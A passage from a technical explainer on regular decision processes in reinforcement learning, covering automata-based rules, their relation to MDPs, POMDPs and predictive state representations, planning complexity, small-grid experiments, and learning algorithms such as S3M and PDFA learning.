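| `icy`, with an undamaged car now at A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
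| `wet` but not `icy`, with an undamaged car now at A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The condition "but not `icy`" makes the rules mutually exclusive. Every icy history is also wet, because it contains rain and no temperature above 5 °C afterwards, so without this condition both rules would apply on an icy day.

The model has no rule for a dry road, so the driver can only set off after rain. A complete model needs a third rule, for example one that makes driving on a dry road always safe. The weather is not in P′, so it stays the same during the drive. For the weather to change, the model needs another action, such as waiting for a day, with its own rules.

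The formula `icy` also requires the frost to come immediately after the rain. If Monday is rainy, Tuesday is dry at 1 °C, and Wednesday is dry and freezing, the road counts as wet but not icy. To include this case, a designer can insert `(¬(temp>2))*` between `rain` and `temp<0`.

### The same process as an automaton

One automaton can track both formulas. Suppose that each step is a day and that rain falls only when it is warmer than 2 °C. Four states are then enough:

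| Automaton state | Rain | No rain, below 0 °C | No rain, 0 to 2 °C | No rain, above 2 and up to 5 °C | No rain, above 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road (start) | Fresh rain | Dry road | Dry road | Dry road | Dry road |
| Fresh rain | Fresh rain | Icy road | Wet road | Wet road | Dry road |
| Wet road | Fresh rain | Wet road | Wet road | Wet road | Dry road |
| Icy road | Fresh rain | Icy road | Icy road | Wet road | Dry road |

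Each state of the automaton comes with the probabilities for driving from A in an undamaged car, instead of being marked as accepting or rejecting. With the extra rule for dry roads, the chance of damage is 0 on a dry road, 0.02 after fresh rain or on a wet road, and 0.2 on an icy road. "Fresh rain" and "Wet road" have the same probabilities but must be separate states, because frost on the next day makes the road icy only after fresh rain.

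Here is a week of weather:

| Day | Weather | Automaton state | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rain, 4 °C | Fresh rain | 0.02 |
| Tuesday | No rain, −3 °C | Icy road | 0.2 |
| Wednesday | No rain, 1 °C | Icy road | 0.2 |
| Thursday | No rain, 4 °C | Wet road | 0.02 |
| Friday | No rain, 1 °C | Wet road | 0.02 |
| Saturday | No rain, 7 °C | Dry road | 0 |

The weather is the same on Wednesday and Friday, but driving is ten times as risky on Wednesday.

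In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) define an RDP as a tuple (Q, q₀, δ, e). Q is a finite set of automaton states and q₀ is the start state. The function e(q, a) gives the probability of each observation o when the agent takes action a in automaton state q, and δ(q, a, o) is the next automaton state. They treat the reward as part of the observation, which works if there are only finitely many possible rewards.

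Only the observation is random in this definition. Once the agent has seen it, δ fixes the next automaton state. An agent that knows the automaton therefore always knows which state it is in. Given the actions, the probability of a whole history is a product with one factor per step:

L(h) = e(q₀, a₁)(o₁) · e(q₁, a₂)(o₂) · … · e(qₜ₋₁, aₜ)(oₜ)

Papers on RDPs use two kinds of transducer, which are automata with outputs. A Mealy machine's output depends on its state and its current input, while a Moore machine's output depends only on its state. For the icy road, a Mealy machine needs only the four states above, because it can read the car's position and today's weather from its current input. A Moore machine has to store both in its state. It can need about 40 states, because there are ten possible combinations of road state and today's weather, and four situations for the car (undamaged at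 A, undamaged at B, damaged at B, or stranded). Ronca and De Giacomo use Moore machines, and Abadi and Brafman use Mealy machines.

Abadi and Brafman also show how to translate between rules and automata. To turn rules into an automaton, one builds an automaton for each formula and runs them all in parallel. Their combined state determines the output, which is the transition rule that applies and the rewards that are due. To turn an automaton into rules, one takes the histories that lead to each output. These form a regular set, so some formula describes them, and pairing that formula with the output gives a rule.

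Their example is a slot machine with two arms. At first, arm 1 wins with probability 0.9 and arm 2 with probability 0.2, and the two probabilities swap after every win. As an automaton, the process has two states, "even number of wins" and "odd number of wins", and each win moves it to the other state. If an agent pulls arm 1 three times, the probability that it wins, loses and then wins again is 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.144.

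The rule form needs an expression for an even number of wins, such as `(loss + win; loss*; win)*`. The expression printed in the paper, `(loss*; win; loss*; win; loss*)*`, is slightly wrong because it doesn't match a history of only losses, which has zero wins and so an even number. The paper's automaton is correct.

### MDPs and k-order MDPs

An MDP with finitely many states and actions is an RDP whose Mealy machine has a single state, because transitions and rewards depend only on the current observation and action. A k-order MDP is an RDP whose Mealy machine stores the last k steps.

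The slot machine is an RDP but not a k-order MDP for any k. A history of one win followed by k losses has the same last k steps as a history of k + 1 losses, but the better arm is different.

The T-maze is a standard test of memory with the same property. In the version of Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, an agent starts at one end of a corridor of length 10, where a signal shows whether the goal will be to the left or the right of the junction at the other end. Every cell along the corridor looks the same, and the junction doesn't show where the goal is. The agent can walk back and forth for as long as it likes, so the signal can drop out of any window. An automaton has to remember only the signal and the agent's position, which takes 2 · 13 = 26 states and a start state. (Deb and colleagues add a step counter, because their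 episodes have a fixed length.)

### POMDPs

Every RDP is also a POMDP. Its hidden state is the automaton state, which is a regular function of what the agent has observed. Conversely, Brafman and De Giacomo prove that a POMDP has an equivalent RDP if every hidden variable is a regular function of the observations so far, because an automaton can then compute the hidden variables.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a hidden variable in a simulated gene therapy. An agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four gene sites. At each step, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75, until the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, possibly with other visits in between. After that, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent cannot see which phase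 the patient is in, but an observer who knows the rule can work it out from the visits, using a five-state automaton that tracks how much of the sequence is complete. Q-learning without such a memory left the patient in the first phase in 58% of the evaluation episodes.

In most POMDPs, the observations do not determine the hidden state. A small example is the float-reset problem, which *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) takes from earlier work. The system has five hidden states in a row and starts in the rightmost one. The action "float" moves it one place to the left or right at random and always produces the observation 0. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost state and produces a 1 if it was already there and a 0 otherwise.

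If the agent floats several times and then resets, the probability of seeing a 1 depends on how often it floated. Starting from zero floats, the probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125, and they keep falling towards 0.2 without reaching it. An automaton with N states can assign at most N different probabilities to this event, so no finite automaton can reproduce the whole series. Float-reset is therefore a POMDP but not an RDP.

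This answers a question left open by the 2019 paper, in which Brafman and De Giacomo called RDPs "most likely" a strict subclass of POMDPs. Research on stochastic processes already contained another example. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) discusses the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a hidden Markov model, which is in effect a POMDP without actions. It needs infinitely many states if each state must be determined by the previous state and the observation. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) describes a version with inputs for which the same is true.

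Since RDPs are POMDPs, any general algorithm for POMDPs also works on them. Deb and colleagues point out that this helps little, because planning and learning in general POMDPs are intractable. Efficient algorithms exist for special classes of POMDPs, but none of these classes contains all RDPs. Some algorithms, for example, assume that the last few steps reveal the hidden state, which is false in the T-maze.

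### Approximating a POMDP

Still, Brafman and De Giacomo prove that for every POMDP with discounted rewards and every ε > 0, there is an RDP whose optimal policy is ε-optimal for the POMDP, meaning that the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible.

The proof starts by ignoring rewards after the first H steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these later rewards are together worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), so a policy that is optimal for the first H steps loses at most that much. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 44 steps are enough, since 0.9⁴⁴/0.1 ≈ 0.097.

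Over H steps there are only finitely many histories. The proof makes each history a separate automaton state and takes the probabilities for the next observation from the POMDP. The resulting RDP matches the POMDP exactly for H steps.

The number of histories is finite but usually enormous. Float-reset has about 6 · 10¹⁶ possible histories of 44 steps. An automaton that counts the floats since the last reset needs at most 45 states for those steps, because the position before a reset doesn't matter afterwards. The proof treats every history as different, so it would produce the large automaton even when a small one exists. Brafman and De Giacomo leave finding better constructions and bounding their size to future work.

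The theorem is therefore mainly about what RDPs can express. It doesn't show that replacing a POMDP with an RDP makes planning easier. The construction also starts from a known POMDP, so it doesn't help an agent that has only observations.

### Predictive state representations

Predictive state representations (PSRs), which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, also avoid hidden states. A test is a possible sequence of future actions and observations. Its prediction is the probability that the agent will see these observations if it takes these actions. A linear PSR has a finite set of core tests, and the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the core tests' predictions. The current values of these core predictions serve as the state.

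Float-reset needs five core tests. In the first, the agent resets at once and sees a 1, and in the others it first floats one, two, three or four times. After a reset, the predictions p₁ to p₅ are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. After a float, each number moves one place to the left, and the new last number is

0.0625p₁ − 0.0625p₂ − 0.75p₃ + 0.75p₄ + p₅ = 0.3125

Five numbers and a fixed formula thus generate the infinite series that no finite automaton can reproduce.

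Singh and colleagues compare models using an infinite matrix with a row for every history, a column for every test, and the predictions as entries. A system is an RDP exactly when this matrix has finitely many different rows. In an RDP, two histories that lead to the same automaton state have the same row, and there are only finitely many states. Conversely, if there are finitely many different rows, the rows themselves can serve as automaton states, because the row of a history determines which row follows after each action and observation.

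A POMDP's matrix can have infinitely many different rows, as float-reset's does, but its rank is limited. With n hidden states, every row is a weighted average of n basic rows, so at most n rows are linearly independent. A linear PSR with n core tests can model any system of rank n. This includes some systems that no finite POMDP can model, because the weights in a PSR can be negative, while those in a POMDP are probabilities. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rank-3 system that Herbert Jaeger described in 1998.

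From least to most general, the models are MDPs, k-order MDPs, RDPs, POMDPs and linear PSRs. RDPs are the most general of these that one can always turn into a finite-state MDP.

### What regularity leaves out

In an RDP, the past affects the future only through the state of a finite automaton. An RDP therefore cannot represent tasks that require unlimited counting, such as rewarding a robot when it has served exactly as many cups as guests requested.

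Regularity also rules out effects that build up without end. Suppose a machine survives its nth use with probability 0.5 + 0.4/n. This probability differs for every n, so no finite automaton can give all the values exactly. But an automaton that counts to 100 and then uses 0.5 is never off by more than 0.004, so an RDP can approximate the machine well.

If runs have a fixed maximum length, there are only finitely many histories, so the regularity requirement excludes nothing. The practical limit is the size of the automaton. For example, in a run of 100 steps with at most one request or serving per step, the difference between requests and servings lies between −100 and 100, so an automaton with 201 states can track it.

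For runs of unlimited length, a finite memory is enough exactly when the dependence on the past is regular. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), which studies fairness in sequences of decisions, proves this for functions that assign one of finitely many values to each history. Such a function can be made Markovian by adding a finite memory to the state if and only if the histories with each value form a regular set. A model that goes beyond regular dependence therefore needs unlimited memory, such as the stack of a pushdown reward machine.

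### Is an RDP only an MDP with more states?

Anyone who knows an RDP's automaton can turn the RDP into a finite MDP by adding the automaton's state to the observation. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), whose own model in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* adds promises about future behaviour, conclude that RDPs have the same expressive power as finite MDPs and that their advantage is a shorter and clearer description. Brafman and De Giacomo call RDPs more expressive than MDPs. Both claims are correct under different assumptions. An MDP can represent the icy road if the designer can add states, but not if the state must be what the agent observes.

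The method of adding states isn't new either. According to Corazza and colleagues, Bacchus and colleagues translated temporal formulas for both transitions and rewards into extra state variables before anyone defined RDPs.

One reply to the objection is that the rules can be much shorter than the MDP. Suppose an action's effect depends on whether it rained exactly 20 days ago, counting today as day 1. The expression `true*; rain; true; …; true`, with 19 copies of `true` after `rain`, describes this in one line. An automaton has to record whether it rained on each of the last 20 days, because each of these days will eventually be the one that matters. This takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

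This advantage has limits. A designer could also describe the million states compactly, with 20 yes/no variables that shift by one place every day, but would have to work out these variables by hand. Short rules don't necessarily make planning easier either, since the planner may still have to deal with all the states they imply.

The stronger reply is that a learner for RDPs has to find the automaton, given only actions, observations and rewards. An ordinary MDP learner needs a state that makes the process Markovian, and in the T-maze the observations alone do not provide one.

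Abadi and Brafman give personal health tracking as an example. A device records pulse, glucose, meals and exercise, but the effect of a meal or a workout may depend on what happened over the preceding days, and nobody knows in advance which sequences of events matter. An RDP learner could look for patterns of recorded events that make low blood sugar likely. Its policy would then depend on events that a patient can recognise, if the automaton is small enough to read.

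## How is a regular decision process solved when its rules are known?

A planner that knows an RDP's rules can turn the RDP into an ordinary MDP and solve that with dynamic programming. The construction in *Regular Decision Processes* resembles the product MDP for the coffee robot, except that the automaton states also determine which transition probabilities apply.

### The product construction

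Suppose the rules contain n formulas, φ₁ to φₙ, some from transition rules and some from reward rules. The planner builds a DFA for each formula and runs all of them on the history of observations and actions. A state of the new MDP is then a tuple

(s, q₁, …, qₙ)

where s is the latest observation and qⱼ is the current state of the jth DFA.

To find the effect of an action a in this state, the planner looks for a transition rule for a whose DFA is accepting. There is at most one, because the formulas for the same action are mutually exclusive. If that rule is (φᵢ, a, P′, π), then

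T((s, q₁, …, qₙ), a, (s′, q′₁, …, q′ₙ)) = the probability that π gives to the values of P′ in s′

on two conditions. The new observation s′ must agree with s on all facts outside P′, and every DFA must make the move that s′ dictates, q′ⱼ = δⱼ(qⱼ, s′). All other transitions have probability 0. If no rule for a has an accepting DFA, the action is unavailable. The reward in a state is the sum of the amounts rⱼ over all reward rules whose DFAs are accepting.

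The DFAs have to read the first observation before the agent's first action. The published definition omits this step, so a robot that starts at the order counter would miss its first request.

For the icy road, two DFAs are enough, one for `wet` and one for `icy`, because the rest of each rule concerns only the current observation. The DFA for `wet` has two states, and the one for `icy` has three: "not icy", "it has just rained" and "icy". This gives six pairs of states, but two can't occur because the road is always wet when it is icy or has just rained. The other four are the rows of the weather table in the previous section.

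### Why the product gives the right answer

Brafman and De Giacomo compare the RDP and the product MDP by their computation trees. The root of each tree is the first observation, and every other node is a longer history. Each node has a branch for every action and every observation that may follow that action, labelled with the action, the probability and the reward. The two trees are the same apart from the names of their nodes.

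The proof is by induction on the length of the history. Let qⱼ be the state that the jth DFA reaches after reading a history h. Because the DFAs are deterministic, h leads to exactly one product state. Each qⱼ is accepting exactly when h satisfies φⱼ, so the same transition rule, with the same probabilities, and the same reward rules apply in both models. Every DFA then reads the next observation, and the longer history again corresponds to exactly one product state.

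Any policy thus has the same expected return in both models. The product MDP is finite, so it has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state. This policy is also optimal for the RDP. The agent can follow it there by updating the DFAs after each observation and forgetting the rest of the history.

Brafman and De Giacomo conclude that every RDP has an optimal policy that is regular. They define a regular policy as a list of pairs (φ, a), where φ is a formula and a is an action. Exactly one of the formulas must be true of any history the policy can produce, unless no action is possible. Such a list always exists because the histories that lead to a given product state form a regular set, which an LDLf formula can describe. For the icy road, a regular policy might be "if `icy`, wait for a day; otherwise drive".

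### A 3 × 3 grid

Lenaers and van Otterlo illustrate RDPs with a grid of nine cells. The agent starts at the top left. Moving east from the bottom centre succeeds with probability 0.1 if the agent has just come from the bottom left, and with probability 1 otherwise. Two formulas express the condition:

- `⟨true*; bottom-left; bottom-centre⟩end`: success with probability 0.1
- `⟨true*; ¬bottom-left; bottom-centre⟩end`: success with probability 1

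They compare two routes to the bottom right, both starting with a step down to the middle left. The outer route then goes through the bottom left and the bottom centre, and the inner route through the centre of the grid and the bottom centre. According to the formulas, the last move succeeds with probability 0.1 on the outer route and 1 on the inner route. The paper swaps these two values.

The example doesn't specify what happens when the move fails. Suppose that the agent stays where it is. A single automaton with three states can then track both formulas:

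| Automaton state | On bottom left | On bottom centre | On any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Bottom left | Clear | Clear |
| Bottom left | Bottom left | Penalty | Clear |
| Penalty | Bottom left | Clear | Clear |

Nine cells and three automaton states make 27 pairs, but the agent can reach only ten of them. In the bottom left cell, the automaton is always in the state "Bottom left". In the bottom centre, it is in "Penalty" or "Clear", depending on where the agent came from. In the other seven cells, it is always in "Clear".

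The penalty lasts only one attempt. After a failed move, the agent's last two observations are both "bottom centre", so the second formula applies and the next attempt is certain to succeed. From the penalty state, the agent needs 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.9 steps on average to reach the bottom right. The outer route takes 3 + 1.9 = 4.9 steps on average, and the inner route takes 4. An agent in the bottom centre should go east in either case, so here it can act optimally without the automaton. A planner still needs the automaton to compute the right values.

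This changes if the penalty lasts for as long as the agent stays in the bottom centre. The first formula then becomes `⟨true*; bottom-left; bottom-centre; bottom-centre*⟩end`, and the only change to the table is that the observation "bottom centre" in "Penalty" leads back to "Penalty". There are still ten reachable states. An agent that keeps trying now needs ten attempts on average, or 13 steps for the whole outer route. It does better to step up, come back down and then go east, which takes three steps from the bottom centre and six in all. The optimal action in the bottom centre is now "up" in "Penalty" and "east" in "Clear", so the agent needs the automaton.

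The general construction would use one DFA for each formula. Each of the two DFAs needs three states, which gives 9 · 3 · 3 = 81 combinations, of which still only ten are reachable. Lenaers and van Otterlo therefore build the product step by step. Their algorithm starts from the start state, tries the available actions, moves all automata forward and adds the resulting states, so it never creates a state that the agent can't reach. The result, which they call minimal, may still contain states that a planner could merge. For example, if the move east always succeeded, the two states for the bottom centre would behave identically, but the algorithm would still create both.

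### What the computation costs

The cost has two parts, building the automata and solving the MDP. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, break the first part into three steps:

1. Translate the LTLf or LDLf formula into an alternating automaton, which can require several runs to succeed at once. Its size is proportional to that of the formula.
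2. Turn this into a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which can have several possible runs on the same history and accepts if any of them succeeds. This can increase the size exponentially.
3. Turn the NFA into a DFA, which can increase the size exponentially again.

The planner can't skip the last step and use the smaller NFA. One run of an NFA may fail while another succeeds, so one run doesn't show whether a rule applies. In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, De Giacomo and Rubin (2018) explain that if an agent with a temporal goal could choose the run, it would need to foresee the future. If the environment chose instead, it could pick failing runs forever, even after the agent had achieved the goal.

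The second part, solving the MDP, takes time polynomial in the number of product states and actions. The number of product states can be huge because the sizes of the DFAs multiply.

Computing an optimal policy is in 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of length n. Brafman and De Giacomo also state that finding a policy whose value is at least a given number is 2EXPTIME-hard, so every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Their proof sketch starts from planning for an LTLf goal when actions have uncertain outcomes, a problem that De Giacomo and Rubin had studied. An RDP can express such a goal by giving a reward when the agent achieves it and then moving the agent to a state it cannot leave.

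The 2018 hardness proof assumed that a successful plan never visits the same state twice, which is false for plans with memory. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) identified this mistake and gave a new proof that also covers random outcomes, so the lower bound still holds.

They also found that the product construction can fail for planners that assume fairness instead of using probabilities. Fairness means that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Suppose an agent moves between three cells in a row, and from the middle cell it may go either left or right. The goal is to be in the left cell at some point and again two steps later. If the moves are random, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 1. An environment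 that strictly alternates between left and right is also fair, but the agent never succeeds in it. The product, however, splits the middle cell into two states, depending on which cell the agent came from. The alternating environment always sends an agent that came from the left to the right, so it counts as unfair in the product, and the planner wrongly concludes that the agent will succeed. RDPs avoid this problem because their transitions have probabilities, which the product preserves.

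The policy can also be enormous. De Giacomo and Rubin describe a task in which the environment produces blocks of n bits, then a marker and one last block. The agent must announce whether the last block occurred before the marker. To do this, it has to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible blocks it has seen, and there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible sets of blocks. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion sets. The formula's length grows only with the square of n.

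De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a rule written in the past-tense version of LTLf or LDLf has a DFA at most exponentially larger than the formula, rather than doubly exponentially larger. The DFA can store one bit for each part of the formula and update the bits at every step. For example, the condition `¬delivery S request` ("nobody has delivered since the last request") needs a single bit. The bit becomes true on a request, becomes false on a delivery and otherwise stays the same, which gives the two states of the coffee robot's reward machine. If all rules are in such a logic, solving the decision process is EXPTIME-complete, so exponential time is enough.

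The designer must write the rules in a past-time logic from the start, because translating them from the ordinary logics can cancel the gain. The best known translations can make a formula doubly exponentially longer for LDLf and triply exponentially longer for LTLf. This requirement is often no obstacle for RDPs, since conditions such as "it has rained and not been warm since" already describe the past.

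Brafman and De Giacomo still consider RDPs much easier to solve than POMDPs, for which infinite-horizon planning is undecidable. They also cite experiments in which DFAs usually stayed compact. Fixing a maximum length for the formulas removes one of the two exponentials, and the formulas can still refer to events arbitrarily far back.

### Experiments on small grids

Even with the automata in place, an agent may not know the probabilities and rewards. Lenaers and van Otterlo tested how hard it is to learn a good policy in that case. The environment updated the automata, and the agent saw the product state but not the rules. It learned by a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an action's value from the total rewards that followed it in past episodes (attempts at the task). Each experiment had 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 50 steps per episode, and the agent explored at random in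 10% of its steps.

The first experiment used three goals, each with a reward of 1,000, on grids of increasing size. The easiest was to visit two neighbouring cells in order. Another took the agent through the centre of the grid, and the hardest took it to the opposite corner and back. The experiment measured how often the value came within 10% of the maximum. For the two harder goals, this frequency fell steeply between the 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids and reached zero at 7 × 7.

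In the second experiment, the agent had to visit the bottom left, the centre and the bottom right of a 5 × 5 grid in that order and then finish at the top right. The shortest path has 16 steps, and the chance that none of them is random is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Without reward shaping, the agent hardly ever got the reward, and its average return stayed just below zero. With shaping based on the distance to an accepting automaton state, it took somewhat longer to learn but earned far more. It also discovered many more product states, because it got past the first stages of the task. Shaping also made the decline on larger grids much less steep.

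Both experiments measure the difficulty of learning rather than planning. The 5 × 5 task has at most 100 product states (25 cells times four stages of progress), so a planner that knows the rules can solve it almost instantly.

The third experiment added a safety rule on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent earned 50 points for visiting the bottom left cell, lost 1 point for every step and finished at the top right. A shield kept the agent out of the middle left cell by removing all actions that led there. The product had fewer states, but learning got worse, so fewer states do not guarantee easier learning. Lenaers and van Otterlo suspect that learning got worse because the agent could now enter the goal cell from one neighbouring cell instead of two. The rule also lengthens the shortest path from six steps to eight, so even a perfect learner would earn two points less.

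The safety formula in the paper contains a mistake. It requires `¬left-column ∧ ¬middle-row` at every step, which forbids the whole column and the whole row, including the start cell. The correct condition is `¬(left-column ∧ middle-row)`, which the experiment evidently enforced.

The last experiment made the transitions depend on history. The agent crossed a grid of five columns and two rows from the top left to the top right. In the ordinary version, every move succeeded with probability 0.8. In the history-dependent version, moving east from the third cell of the top row succeeded with probability 0.1 if the agent had come from the second cell. This dependence added one state to the product, but the agent learned much less well.

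Part of that difference comes from the task itself, because even an optimal policy would earn less than in the ordinary version. There, the direct route of four moves takes 5 steps on average. By the printed formula, the penalty ends after one failed attempt, as in the 3 × 3 example, and the direct route takes about 5.9 steps. If the penalty lasted until the agent left the cell, the direct route would take 13.75 steps, and a detour through the bottom row would be best at 7.5.

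These experiments give early evidence that the size of the product is a poor guide to how hard learning is. They used one simple learning method on grids of at most 49 cells, so they don't show how other methods would do on larger problems.

### Tools and scale today

Lenaers and van Otterlo built their automata with FLLOAT, a Python tool, and connected it to their own web application. The product construction has hardly changed since. *LANTERN* (2026), a method for transferring knowledge between reinforcement learning tasks, uses the same kind of product MDP.

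Tools for building automata have improved much, largely through research on synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that satisfy a temporal formula whatever the environment does. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used Spot, an automata library, on 1,145 problems from a synthesis competition. Only 30 problems reached the 300-second time limit while Spot was building the DFAs. The paper's four synthesis methods each solved between 1,005 and 1,060 problems.

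Two techniques help keep the automata manageable. The first creates states only when the search needs them, as Lenaers and van Otterlo did for the product. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this to agents that see only part of the situation, building the automaton over their possible beliefs on demand. The second stores the automaton symbolically, as a compressed diagram of yes/no decisions instead of a list of states. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) presents LydiaSyft+, a prototype that translates past-tense formulas directly into such diagrams.

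*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) notes that translating LTL formulas over infinite runs into deterministic automata still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, although shrinking the intermediate DFAs can make synthesis much faster in practice. The benchmark results are for synthesis, which involves no probabilities. A planner for an RDP must still combine the automata with the environment and solve the resulting MDP, which may have too many states to solve exactly even if the DFAs take only seconds to build.

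## How can an agent learn an unknown regular decision process by acting in it?

An agent that doesn't know an RDP's rules has to find out which histories lead to the same automaton state and estimate what follows them, and each task depends on the other. For example, the two-armed slot machine swaps its arms' chances of winning, 0.9 and 0.2, after every win. Ten pulls can produce 4¹⁰ histories, about a million, but these lead to only two automaton states. If the agent knew that only the parity of the number of wins matters, it could pool histories with the same parity and estimate both probabilities from a few dozen pulls. Otherwise, it has to repeat two histories many times each to estimate what follows them before it can tell that they belong together.

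### Clustering histories

Abadi and Brafman published the first learning algorithm for RDPs in 2020. It is called S3M ("Sample, Merge, Mealy Machine") and repeats five steps:

1. The agent collects traces by acting in the environment.
2. For every history and action in the traces, S3M counts which observations came next.
3. It merges histories with similar counts into clusters.
4. A general-purpose automata learner builds a Mealy machine that outputs the right cluster for each recorded history.
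5. In the next round of sampling, the agent's state is the observation together with the machine's state.

To compare two distributions P and Q, S3M uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they are the same:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose arm 1 won 90% of the time after one history and 85% of the time after another. The divergence is 0.01, so S3M would probably merge the two histories. If the rates were 90% and 20%, the divergence would be 1.15. S3M tries several thresholds for merging and keeps the clustering that makes the data most likely, with a penalty for having many clusters.

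Histories in the same cluster can belong to different automaton states. In the T-maze, an agent sees the same corridor whether the signal was "left" or "right", so clustering groups these histories together. The Mealy machine can still assign them different states, because they lead to different clusters at the junction.

S3M plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many runs from the current situation and favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The search needs only samples from the learned model, so it never lists all the product states.

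Abadi and Brafman tested S3M on four small tasks:

- **Rotating:** the slot machine above.
- **Malfunction:** the arms win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but after k pulls the better arm cannot win for one turn.
- **Cheat:** both arms win with probability 0.2 until the agent has pulled them in a secret order. After that, every pull wins.
- **Maze:** the goal is five steps away on a 4 × 4 grid. Moves go the wrong way 10% of the time, and the agent's orientation turns by 90° after every third action.

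An agent that used Q-learning to favour rewarding actions while sampling found optimal or near-optimal policies. An agent that only explored did reasonably well except in the cheat task, probably because it seldom followed the secret order there. R-Max, with the latest observation as its state, did much worse than either agent on the slot machines and somewhat worse in the maze.

The learned machines had many more states than necessary. After 150,000 steps, the average Euclidean distance between predicted and true distributions was about 0.1 on the slot machines and 0.19 in the maze. When an arm can only win or lose, a distance of 0.1 means the predicted chance of winning is off by 7 percentage points. The predictions were accurate enough to find good policies, but the extra states make those policies harder for users to read.

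### Why single histories are too rare

S3M needs the same history to occur several times, which can take exponentially many episodes. Ronca and De Giacomo show this on a grid with two rows and m columns. Each column has an enemy in either its top or bottom cell. At every step, the agent chooses a row in the next column and earns 1 if it avoids the enemy there. After the last column, it starts again at the first. Whenever the agent hits an enemy, all enemies switch between two sets of probabilities. Suppose each enemy is in the top cell with probability 0.7 under one set and 0.3 under the other. The automaton has to track only the column and which set is in use, so it has 2m states.

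If the agent picks rows at random, two episodes that have agreed so far also agree on the next step with probability 0.5 · (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.29. With 20 columns, two whole crossings match with probability 0.29²⁰, or about 2 in 100 billion. Among a million episodes, only about nine pairs would match. Ronca and De Giacomo prove that the number of episodes needed for a repeat grows exponentially with m under every policy, if no probability in the grid exceeds about 0.7.

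When a history occurs only once, S3M has only one outcome for it. If that outcome is a hit, S3M assigns the history to the cluster where hits are most common, even if the hit was bad luck. In this grid, the single outcome points to the wrong row 30% of the time.

### Random exploration as a probabilistic automaton

Ronca and De Giacomo avoid this problem by building the automaton one state at a time and pooling the data of all histories that lead to the same state. Their algorithm uses a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which generates random strings. Each state has a probability for every symbol and for ending the string, and the current state and the generated symbol together determine the next state.

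**Explore.** At each step, the agent stops the episode with a small probability p. Otherwise, it picks one of its |A| actions at random. An episode is then a random string whose symbols are triples of action, observation and reward. The RDP and this policy together form a PDFA with the same states as the RDP's automaton. In state q, the symbol (a, o, r) has the probability

λ(q, aor) = (1 − p)/|A| · P(o, r | q, a)

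**Learn the PDFA.** This step uses AdaCT, an algorithm that Borja Balle, Jorge Castro and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2013. On the slot machine, such an algorithm starts with one state for the empty history and four candidates, one for each combination of arm and outcome. It then compares how episodes continue from each. If we ignore the small chance of stopping, an episode begins with "arm 1, win" 45% of the time. After an initial win, the next symbol is "arm 1, win" only 10% of the time, so the algorithm turns the win candidates into a new state. After an initial loss, the figure is 45% again, so the algorithm merges the loss candidates with the start state. From the new state, a win leads back to the start state and a loss leaves the state unchanged. The result has two states, and the algorithm pools the data from all histories that lead to the same state.

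To build an MDP, the algorithm multiplies the learned probabilities by |A|/(1 − p), which removes the effect of the random policy. It adds together the probabilities of symbols that lead to the same next state with the same reward.

Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, computes the best action for each automaton state. For a discount factor γ of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the proof requires 77 rounds of value iteration.

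**Map the policy back.** The agent follows this policy by tracking the learned automaton's state, as it would in a known RDP.

The number of states in the automaton is unknown, so the algorithm tries 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. For a guess of ℓ, it ends the episode with probability 1/(10ℓ + 1) at each step, so episodes average 10ℓ steps. If the guess is at least the true number n, at least 90% of episodes are long enough to reach any state that can be reached in n steps. The number of actions per guess also grows, to about 5.6 million at ℓ = 20. The algorithm discards the old data with each new guess because changing the stopping probability changes the PDFA.

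### The seven parameters

The learner has a PAC guarantee whose bound is polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and seven parameters. Three of them need exact definitions:

- **Reachability (ρ)** is the smallest non-zero probability with which an agent that acts at random reaches a given automaton state within n steps.
- **Distinguishability (μ)** compares histories by what follows them when the agent acts at random. If two histories have different futures at all, some continuation must be more likely after one of them than after the other by at least μ.
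- **The degree of determinism (η)** is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation, over all histories and actions. It is 1 if the environment is deterministic.

Here are all seven for the enemy grid with ten columns and γ = 0.9:

| Parameter | Value in the grid |
|---|---|
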